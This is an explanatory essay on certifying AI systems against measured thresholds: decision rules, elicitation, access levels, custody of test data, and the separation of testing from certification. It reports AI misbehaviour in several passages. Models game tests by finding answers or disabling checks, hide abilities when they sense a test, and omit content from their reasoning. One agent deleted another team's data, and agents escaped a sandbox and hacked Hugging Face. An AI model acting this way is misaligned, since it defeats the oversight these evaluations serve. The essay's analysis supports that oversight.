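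A scheme can allow several attempts if it makes each one harder to pass. The overall risk of wrongly passing a system stays near 5% over five attempts if the risk on each attempt is only about 1%. In the 400-trial example, this means allowing at most 10 failures per attempt instead of 12. The developer must also disclose every attempt, including any it made privately on the official questions.

UKAS also describes rules with a third outcome besides pass and fail. In one of its examples, a pressure of up to 120 kilopascals passes, anything over 130 fails, and results in between lead to a retest. An AI scheme could also retest near misses, provided the rule sets the size of the second test beforehand and accounts for the extra chance of passing that a retest gives.

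### Errors that a guard band does not cover

A guard band allows only for the uncertainty the tester has estimated. If the test is poor, the interval may be narrow but still far from the true value. Testers of AI systems have several reasons to worry about this.

The first is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. A model may do badly because the prompt confused it, it had too little time to reason, or its safeguards were on. The International Network advises testers to experiment with prompts and settings, but not on the questions they use for the final result. Otherwise they may tune the prompt to the test and overestimate the model's ability. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests reserving 20–30% of the questions for the final score and using the rest for tuning. If 400 final trials each need a new question, the tester would need a bank of roughly 1,300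 to 2,000 questions.

A model can also score well without having the ability in question. It may have seen the questions in training, which is why testers keep their test data private. Some models look up the answers online or disable the checks they are failing. Inflated scores lead to false passes when the certificate is for competence, such as accuracy in reading X-rays, and to false failures when it is for the absence of a dangerous ability.

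Many tests use another language model as the grader. If that grader misses one failure in five, a system that failed 15 of 400 trials will appear to have failed 12, and will pass. The International Network therefore wants testers to compare automated grades with human ones on a representative sample. The decision rule could then add the grader's error to the uncertainty.

A harder problem is that a model may behave better when it has clues that it is being tested. Testers look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating.

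This kind of evidence is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al.), AISI's technical report of December 2026, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are deteriorating, some faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. Still, a certifier has less reason than in 2025 to treat clean-looking reasoning as proof that a low score is genuine.

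Finally, the product can change after the test. Developers update models often, and a company that hosts a model may compress it to save money, which can alter its answers. A certificate should therefore identify the exact version and settings that the tester measured. Retesting after every update could catch such changes, but it could also fail a good system by chance. A system with a true failure rate of 2% passes the 400-trial test 94% of the time, so over 12 monthly retests it would have a better than even chance of failing at least once. Larger tests or a planned second stage would reduce these false alarms.

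### Who should have to prove what?

In the 400-trial example, a result of 12 failures or fewer shows that the rate is below 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is above 5% would take at least 28 failures. A result between 13 and 27 proves neither, so the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. An applicant for a certificate should have that burden, because it is asking other people to rely on the product. A regulator that wants to fine the developer should have to prove the breach, as the police do with speeding drivers. A system with 20 failures would then get neither a certificate nor a fine.

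The applicant's burden of proof should be heaviest when the certificate is for the absence of a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen. A low score is then a pass, so weak prompts, a small budget or a broken tool all make a false pass more likely. Suppose a model can do 20% of the tasks with good prompts but only 2% with the tester's. The tester sees 8 successes in 400 trials and calculates an upper bound of 3.6%. Running more trials with the same prompts would bring that bound closer to 2%, even though the model can do 20% of the tasks.

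The developer should have to show both that the score was low and that the test was strong enough to find the ability. The developer knows the model best and profits from the certificate, while strangers would suffer most of the harm from a mistake. The tester could run the same procedure on another model known to have the ability, and void the test if the procedure doesn't find it. This would expose a weak test, but it would not rule out that the developer's model hides its abilities unusually well.

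Developers can fairly reply that nobody can prove an ability is absent, since there is always another prompt to try. A tester that can demand more elicitation at any time also has the kind of discretion the decision rule was supposed to remove. The rule should therefore set the amount of effort in advance, for example in expert hours, computing budget and required methods, and the certificate should state it. How much effort is enough remains unsettled. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists which elicitation work to prioritise on a limited budget among the questions the network's members have not answered.

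### When a threshold stops measuring what it should

A test can be sound when a scheme adopts it and lose its value as models improve. METR's time horizon is a well-documented case. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its tasks included relatively few that the newest models could not do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a certificate required a horizon below 16 hours, the estimate would meet the threshold, but the upper end of the interval would be about four times the limit. No reasonable decision rule could have passed the model or proved a breach.

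METR has since added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed the length of task that leading models could complete doubling every four months. At that pace, models would catch up with a test whose longest tasks are four times the best model's horizon in about eight months, so reviewing a scheme's thresholds every three years would be far too slow.

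The new tasks also include some that need judgement, which are harder to score. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design AI evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. Results like this depend on human graders, who are slow and may disagree. Certifiers who want a cheap, repeatable number will be tempted to test only what a computer can mark, even if the danger lies in other tasks.

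The trend in METR's data is more reliable than any single value. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raised the horizons by 28–47%. That increase matters more to a certifier than to a forecaster, because a certifier has to decide whether a particular model is above or below a threshold.

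The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that it is much easier for a model to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A safety margin of "ten times below the danger level" could therefore give much more protection at some points on the scale than at others.

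Critics go further and doubt that such tests reflect real work at all. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compared horizons at 80% success with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons inside the two companies. Some gap is expected, because Naam derived the estimates from another index, not METR's tests, and work inside a company is messier than a benchmark task. But if the gap is close to that large, a threshold based on the benchmark would restrict models long before they could do the real work that worried its designers. That may be an acceptable mistake for a dangerous ability, but it would keep useful systems off the market if applied to ordinary products.

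A scheme can write down in advance what would count as evidence that a threshold no longer works. It might review the threshold if the interval for a leading model spans more than a factor of four, if the test no longer detects an ability in a model known to have it, or if certified systems fail in use much more often than they did in testing. Anyone should be able to submit evidence that others can check, including the developer of a system that has just failed.

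The body that sets the threshold should then decide for all applicants at once. Testers and certifiers will often notice the problem first and should be required to report it, but a certifier that could declare a threshold obsolete during a client's application would have regained the power to waive it. The scheme's owner may be slow to act if it earns money from certificates, so the rules should set a deadline and an interim procedure. If the test is for a dangerous ability, the certifier should record new results as undetermined and issue no certificates until a better test is ready. For a customer-service chatbot, it could keep using the old threshold and print a warning on the certificate.

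## What access does a certifier need, and who should hold the test data?

Even when a scheme fixes the decision rule in advance, the developer often decides what the certifier can measure by choosing the model version, the time allowed and the accompanying documents. A certifier that sees only what the developer supplies depends on the developer, even if the developer doesn't pay it.

Suppose a developer has run 20 internal safety tests, and its model breached the threshold in three. If the developer chooses which ten reports to give the certifier, it can leave out all three. The certifier has an 89% chance of getting at least one of the three if it draws ten reports at random from the full list.

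A developer can also withdraw access, so an evaluator may soften its findings to be invited to test the next model. AEF-1 is a standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members test AI systems. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that AEF-1 cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing current evaluations. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for protection against retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. But funding would not replace lost access. A certification scheme can go further by making access a condition of the certificate, so that a developer that shuts out the certifier gets no certificate.

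### What each kind of access lets a certifier check

| Access | Threshold claims a certifier can check | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Accuracy, refusal rates, and how often attacks get past the safeguards | Abilities behind the safeguards; risks from unreleased versions |
| Versions without safeguards | Whether a dangerous ability stays under a ceiling when testers use good prompts | Abilities that prompts don't bring out; differences between the tested and released versions |
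| Visible reasoning | Whether a low score reflects refusal, confusion or real inability | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
| Weights and internal signals | Abilities after further training; signs that a model is hiding an ability | Versions the developer kept back; how the company uses the model |
| Training records | Computing power used; whether test questions were in the training data | Runs and data missing from the records |
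| Staff and internal documents | Whether the company reported all its results and followed its own release rules | Forged records, and risks that nobody at the company has noticed |

A tester can learn a lot through the public interface alone. In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its own safety tests, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to trick GPT-6.2 Astra into helping with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time, and with biological weapons 2.9%. For Gemini 4 Neon the rates are 5.7% and 6.2%. Another benchmark, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. One agent, asked to free up space in a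 shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A certifier could set a threshold on any of these rates, because measuring them only requires giving a model tasks and watching what it does. Such outside checks are still fairly scarce. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reported that most public data on model safety come from developers' own evaluations.

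A 1.4% success rate for attacks is weak evidence of how much damage a successful attacker could do. Two models could have the same rate even if one could provide far more information about nerve agents. To certify that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the tester needs a version without safeguards. Otherwise, the tester cannot tell whether the model is unable to help or is refusing to.

Deeper access can also make a test more precise. If a model gives a harmful answer to a question 3% of the time, a tester who sees only the answers needs about 1,100 samples to estimate that rate to within one percentage point. Some developers can show the tester log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each word fragment. If the answer is a single fragment, such as "yes", the tester can read the 3% from one query. The advantage shrinks for long answers, because a model can phrase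 the same harmful advice in many ways.

Testers who are allowed to fine-tune a model, meaning to train it further on their own examples, can bring out abilities that prompts miss. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that testers with full access to a model's internal workings have uncovered harmful behaviour that prompting missed entirely. That evidence comes from openly available models. When they wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried these methods on a closed one. They also warn that one kind of access cannot replace another. For example, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave is very hard to find through prompts, even for a tester who has the whole training dataset.

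A tester can determine whether a model crossed a computing-power threshold only from training records. The tester would multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieved, and the running time. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40% of full speed for 30 days, perform about 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just above the EU's threshold. If the logs left out one week, the total would drop to about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and the model would appear to be below the threshold. The tester therefore also needs evidence from outside the developer, such as a cloud company's invoices.

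### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Two papers from January 2026 try to standardise all this. Charnock and colleagues grade the access an evaluator gets when it tests a model for dangerous abilities:

- **AL1:** the evaluator can query the model, including early versions, versions without safeguards and the visible reasoning. The developer gives basic information about training and safety measures.
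- **AL2:** the evaluator can also fine-tune the model, see log-probabilities and read the safety filters' responses. The developer describes how it ran its internal tests.
- **AL3:** the evaluator gets full access to the model's internal signals and to the filters, along with complete internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

The paper treats time as part of access. Its first two access levels allow at least 20 business days, the period the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most model evaluations. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is enough time to run existing tests but usually not to design new ones or repeat those that broke. A developer could therefore grant extensive access but prevent thorough testing by granting it too late.

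Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a whole company can justify. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Duration and cost | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
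| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Sloppy practices; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

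Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought the technology and organisation needed for the two highest levels did not yet exist and would arrive in 2027 at the earliest. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, so a certificate at that level offers little protection against a developer that lies.

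Auditors can also accurately test the wrong model. A developer may have dozens of versions of a model and may submit the best behaved one. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors check that the model they tested is the one customers use, for example by comparing statistical signatures of the two. This check is worth including in even the cheapest audit against a threshold, because buyers need to know the error rate of the model they will use.

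The access a certifier needs depends on the threshold. For the accuracy of an age check, it needs the finished product, a good set of photographs and proof that the developer sells the same version. For a ceiling on help with pathogens, AL2 seems a reasonable minimum, because a customer or thief may also retrain the model. Neither level of access would be enough to enforce a limit on computing power. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors see records of computing power at AAL-2, but they expect auditors to catch large undisclosed training runs only at AAL-3.

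### Evaluators inside the company

Some risks arise before there is a finished model to test. In July 2026, according to InternetUA, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside developers with the same access as employees. Apollo tests models for deception and would benefit from such arrangements, but its argument about timing is sound.

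Outside reviewers had much less access a year earlier. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and other materials. METR then obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. This kind of access works well for testing the argument a developer has chosen to make, but poorly for finding what the developer left out.

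In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

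The first results show how much a right to redact can matter. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and describe which important evidence they affected. Since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, outsiders must trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

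Bak-Coleman's worry about future access applies here, though METR's record offers some reassurance. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the AI research section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on weak evidence from a staff survey. Anthropic gave METR deeper access five months later. One case cannot show that evaluators never hold back, especially since Anthropic had publicly committed to stronger outside assessment in September.

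The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow redactions only through a time-limited process that protects intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. It would also give evaluators direct contact with the company's board. Confidentiality is easier to protect when certification is against a threshold, because the certifier can publish the threshold, the score, its uncertainty and the decision rule without revealing how the model works. A certification scheme should not let a developer redact any of these four items.

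*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's seven principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. The delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit. But if the developer fixes the model after it fails, the certifier should record the failure and count the test of the new version as a repeat attempt under the decision rule.

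Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's own safety claims. This suits certification, since "the failure rate is below 5%" is such a claim. But a developer that writes all the claims can leave out dangers it doesn't want to discuss, so the certification scheme's owner should decide which claims are tested.

### Who should hold the questions?

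Deep access to a model doesn't help a certifier much if the developer has already trained it on the test questions, or used them to choose the version that scores best. The test data therefore needs its own safeguard. Many testers keep sequestered test data, which the developer cannot see.

In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult unpublished mathematics problems, without mentioning that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch first acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December, in a revised version of its paper. On the same day, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved about 2%.

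Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted that the institute had been wrong not to be more open. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and its promise not to train on them was only verbal.

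Epoch then published more of the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, but Epoch would withhold the solutions to about 50. Epoch also ran its own tests, and in April 2025 the released version of o3 scored about 10%. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. But nobody outside OpenAI could rule out other explanations, because it had held the questions, run the test and announced the score.

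Holding back 50 solutions is a useful but weak check. Suppose a model scores 80% on 250 problems its developer has seen and 70% on 50 equally hard problems the developer has not seen. The ten-point gap is not strong evidence of an inflated score, because its margin of error is about 14 points and chance alone could explain it. A developer that has the problems without the solutions could also hire mathematicians to solve them. A certifier would do better to keep every scored question from the developer and provide a separate set for practice.

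A US government programme follows this approach. In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers have not seen. Organisations submit a task and an original dataset that nobody else can access. Developers submit models that work with NIST's interface. NIST runs the tests and scores every model on the same data with the same metrics. NIST says it protects both the data and the models as "controlled unclassified information", a US category for sensitive material that is not secret.

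AITE's first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST (2026) says in its road map that AITE started with results from one model, and expects it to include hundreds of tasks eventually. NIST publishes each model's name, scores and measures of uncertainty. It sets no pass mark and endorses no product, and it warns that a model's results on these tasks may not carry over to new ones. AITE is therefore a tester and a custodian of test data, and a certifier could build on its results only if the certifier had a threshold for the same task. Such a scheme would also need a rule barring companies from entering models in tests built on their own data.

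Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that they stay out of training data, but private questions can still leak during the test. If a tester queries a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives every question and could store it. A contract can forbid this, though the tester would have trouble checking compliance. It is safer to run the model on the tester's machines, or to retire questions after one use. The Hugging Face incident suggests that models may also search for the answers themselves.

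Keeping test data secret also prevents developers from pointing out errors in the answer key and other researchers from repeating the measurement. The custodian could reduce these problems by letting a second laboratory inspect the full set and by publishing old questions once it has replaced them.

### Trade secrets, stolen weights and hazardous information

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and that deeper access may let an evaluator reconstruct some of its weights. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards. An evaluator that works for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Test transcripts can also contain dangerous details about pathogens or ways around a safety filter.

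Evaluators can be easier targets than the companies they test. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models and later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Developers are vulnerable too. Brundage and colleagues count at least two frontier AI companies that have lost research secrets to theft.

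The simplest protection is for evaluators to work at the developer's offices, on monitored computers they cannot take home. They can then read documents and question staff without copying anything. But the developer controls the room, the network and possibly the tools, so it may see the test questions or notice which problems the evaluators are pursuing. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that also prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests.

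A secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot look into, protects both the developer's weights and the tester's questions. Both parties first agree on a test program. The chip then signs a fingerprint of the program inside the enclave, so each party can confirm that nobody has changed it. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the tester sends in the encrypted questions. The program decrypts both inside the enclave, runs the test and releases only the agreed result, such as the number of failures.

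This arrangement is almost ideal for a fixed threshold, because the certifier mainly needs a count. But it makes elicitation harder, because testers improve their prompts by reading the model's answers and trying again. If the enclave releases only a score, they can't see that a model misunderstood the question or that the grader made a mistake. Testers could develop their prompts on practice questions outside the enclave and use the enclave only for the final run. They would still have to trust the chip's maker, and the developer could still load a different model from the one it sells. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried enclaves with PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

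Cryptography can remove the need for a sealed chip. One method splits each secret number into two random-looking shares. To hide a weight of 7, for example, the developer gives one computer 52 and another 55, which add up to 107. Both computers keep only the last two digits of any result, so 107 counts as 7. To multiply the weight by 3, each computer multiplies its own share and gets 56 and 65. These add up to 121, which counts as 21, the right answer, although neither computer saw the 7. If the test question is secret too, the computers must exchange extra messages for each multiplication.

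A model with 400 billion parameters typically needs about 400 billion multiplications for each word fragment it writes, so the extra work becomes enormous. A tester might have to ask fewer questions or use a simplified model, and both make the result less reliable. Zero-knowledge proofs, another cryptographic method, could show that an answer came from a particular set of weights without revealing the weights. They would help catch a developer that swaps models, but Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

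The US government is now funding or joining research on these methods through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a joint research agreement in March. CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft and later software to study evaluations in which the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential. They intend the work to inform voluntary standards, so it does not give certifiers a right to use these tools or demand access.

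Until such tools work on full-size models, developers will sometimes have a legitimate reason to refuse access that a certifier needs. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditors may. A certifier should go further and withhold the certificate even when the reason is good, because the applicant has to prove its claim. It could still offer a narrower certificate. For instance, a developer that won't give the certifier a version without safeguards could get a certificate stating how often attacks through the public interface succeeded, but not one stating that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

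## How can measurement be kept apart from the decision to certify?

A certifier with full access and secret test questions can still issue a bad certificate if the person who runs the test also wants to approve the client. That person can repeat an unlucky run, drop unfavourable cases or word the report so that a near miss looks like a pass. Many certification schemes therefore assign the measurement and the decision to different people, and sometimes to different organisations.

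### What the international standards require

ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires them to be competent and impartial, and to prevent commercial pressure from affecting their results. Accreditation under this standard provides only limited assurance. NIST's *Certificate of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2025) for iBeta, a Colorado laboratory that tests biometric systems, attests to "technical competence for a defined scope" and a working quality management system, but not to the soundness of any particular test.

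ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 17065:2012* lists evaluation, review and the certification decision as separate steps, and the British age-check scheme follows the same sequence. The people who make the certification decision must not have taken part in the evaluation, according to the clause quoted in European Accreditation's *Question 42.3 Participation of clients in the committees in charge of decision*.

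If a certifier's sister company makes the product or sells advice about it, the standard also requires the certifier's managers, reviewers and decision-makers to stay out of that company's activities. IAS's *Sample 17065 checklist* (2021) reproduces this rule.

Someone other than the tester should decide whether to certify, because a person who has spent weeks on a test tends to defend it, and a fresh reader is more likely to notice a missing run. But this separation does not bind the decision-maker to the data. If the threshold is a 5% failure rate and the laboratory reports 7%, a manager who took no part in the testing can still approve the product. Separation therefore prevents overrides only if the scheme also bans waivers.

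A certificate for an AI management system depends on whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them, not on a measured result. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, including how it assesses risks and assigns responsibility. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. Suppose a company tests its chatbot every month and requires a director to sign off any failure rate above 5%. If the rate is 12% every month and the director always signs, the company has followed its procedure. A good auditor would ask why nothing had improved but would have no threshold to enforce, so buyers who want to know whether the failure rate is below 5% need a different certificate.

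### The FIDO Alliance's biometric certificates

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops ways to log in without passwords, certifies components that recognise a person's fingerprint, face, eye or voice. Its scheme is a useful model for AI because it combines published error limits, outside laboratories and a separate decision-maker.

The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets limits on three kinds of error: letting the wrong person in (a false accept), keeping the right person out (a false reject), and letting in an attacker who uses a fake, such as a printed photograph or a gelatin fingerprint.

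| Level | Minimum test group | Limit on false accepts | Limit on false rejects | Limit on successful fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| BioLevel 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| BioLevel 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| BioLevel 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |

Services that compare a selfie with an identity document have their own levels. The higher one requires at least 100 people and a false-accept rate below 1 in 3,000.

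A laboratory can check for an error rate of 0.01% with only 245 people because it reuses their data. Each person makes several attempts to log in, and the software compares every recorded attempt with everybody else's stored reference. With five attempts each, as in a simulation that FIDO ran, this gives 245 × 5 × 244 = 298,900 comparisons. (The current rules require ten attempts.)

These comparisons aren't independent, since one person whose face resembles many others could cause many of the errors. The laboratory allows for this by bootstrapping. It draws 245 people at random from the group, with repeats allowed, resamples their comparisons and recalculates the error rate. After at least 1,000 rounds, it finds the value that 80% of the recalculated rates fall below. The product passes if that value is under the limit.

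In FIDO's simulation, this guard band allows about 23 false accepts. A direct comparison with the limit would allow 29, and a 95% bound about 17. The 80% bound is fairly lenient, because a product exactly at the limit has roughly a one in five chance of passing. FIDO replies that vendors aim well below the limit to avoid failing by bad luck.

For the third kind of error, the laboratory makes 14 kinds of fake for each of 15 people and tries each fake ten times. Under the 7% limit, at most 10 of the 150 attempts with each kind may succeed. This limit has no guard band. If FIDO applied an 80% bound to these results as well, 10 successes in 150 would give an upper bound of about 9%, and the product would fail. But the test is made harder by the requirement to pass with all 14 kinds. If each kind fooled a product 5% of the time and the results were independent, the product would have only about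 a 14% chance of passing.

### Who decides in the FIDO scheme

The vendor chooses and hires a FIDO-accredited laboratory. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Accredited Biometric Laboratories* requires every such laboratory to comply with ISO/IEC 17025 and show that it can test biometric systems. The FIDO Alliance's (2024) certification policy requires the laboratory to submit a test plan for approval before testing. The vendor sets how strict the matching is, but cannot change the setting during the test. FIDO's secretariat then reads the laboratory's report and approves it, rejects it or asks for clarification.

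Laboratories test products for the FIDO Alliance, which issues the certificates itself. Its laboratory policy (FIDO Alliance, 2019) forbids laboratories to tell a vendor whether its product has been certified. An applicant must submit a report showing that its product passed, so the decision depends on the measurement even though a separate body makes it.

The rule's wording can still be contradictory, however. A table in the 2025 requirements sets the false-accept limit at 0.01% for BioLevel 1+ and 1% for BioLevel 2, but a later passage swaps the two numbers. The table must be right about BioLevel 2, because a flawless result with 25 people can show only that the rate is below about 0.54%, not that it is below 0.01%. But someone who wanted to help a BioLevel 1+ applicant could cite the later passage, where the limit is a hundred times looser. The British age-check scheme contains a similar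 drafting error, so it would be sensible for any scheme to have an outsider check its requirements for contradictions before anyone applies.

Some published figures also come from the vendor. At BioLevels 1 and 2, the vendor must attest, from its own data, to a false-accept rate of at most 1 in 10,000. The laboratory checks that its own results are consistent with this, but its test of 25 people making ten attempts each yields only 6,000 comparisons. A product with a rate of 2 in 10,000 would have about a 30% chance of producing no false accepts in that test, assuming errors are independent. The 2024 policy tells laboratories to treat self-attestation as a checklist item and not to analyse it comprehensively. FIDO makes the self-attested rates available to websites that rely on these products.

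Outsiders are also unlikely to notice an override. The laboratory may send its report only to the vendor and FIDO, and the certificate gives the level achieved but not the measured error rates. If FIDO approved a product that had failed, the laboratory could not publish the report and the vendor would have no reason to complain. Nothing suggests that FIDO has done this. It could remove the doubt by printing the measured rates and their upper bounds on each certificate.

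### Grenfell Tower: three separate bodies that failed together

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people. It spread through cladding and insulation that had come onto the market with test reports and certificates. The final report of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, published in September 2024, examined the bodies that issued those documents. The Building Research Establishment (BRE) ran fire tests, and the British Board of Agrément (BBA) certified building products. UKAS, which also accredits certifiers under the British age-check scheme, accredited both.

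In early 2014 a wall containing insulation made by Celotex failed a fire test at BRE. Celotex tried again in May with fire-resisting magnesium oxide boards in critical positions, and the wall passed. The test report did not mention the boards, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that BRE had been complicit. Celotex then marketed the insulation as acceptable for buildings over 18 metres tall, and contractors installed it on Grenfell Tower.

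A strict decision rule would not have caught this. The report showed a pass, so even a certifier with no power to override the result would have had to accept it. When the decision must follow the measurement, it matters more that people measure and report honestly.

The BBA had certified the tower's cladding panels, made by Arconic. Arconic knew from tests that the panels burned much worse when folded into box-shaped "cassettes", as on the tower, than when riveted flat, and it concealed this from the BBA. The Inquiry blamed Arconic's dishonesty, but also the BBA's incompetence and willingness to accommodate customers. It found that UKAS's assessments lacked rigour and relied too much on the candour of the organisations UKAS assessed.

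All three bodies thus depended on information from someone with a reason to hide problems. If three bodies each miss 10% of dangerous products and their mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous product in 1,000 gets past all of them. If they all trust the same false account, as many as one in ten could get through. Adding another body therefore does little good if it relies on the same documents as the others. The Inquiry also strongly criticised the manufacturers and the government, so it would be wrong to blame the fire on certification alone.

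An AI developer could act much as Celotex did by adding a safety filter for the test and leaving it out of the product. A laboratory report that described the model but not the filter would mislead everyone who relied on it.

The case also shows why laboratories need to be careful about helping clients. The Inquiry found that BRE staff had advised manufacturers on how best to satisfy the test criteria. FIDO forbids laboratories to evaluate a product they helped design, but lets them run "debug sessions" before the official test. These sessions help find broken software, but a laboratory could also use them to coach the vendor. Logging the sessions like any other test would at least show what happened in them.

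### Ways to expose an altered result

Several devices make it harder to change a result without anyone noticing. Each one proves something fairly narrow.

| Device | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan registered in advance | The tester chose the measure, threshold and exclusions before a certain date | That nobody had already run the test privately |
| Report sent to the regulator and developer at the same time | The developer did not edit the report after receiving its copy | That the developer put no pressure on the tester earlier |
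| Log with a fingerprint held by an outsider | Nobody has changed the log since the outsider received the fingerprint | That the entries were true or complete |
| Retained raw data | The reported score follows from the recorded answers | That the questions were fair, or that there were no other runs |
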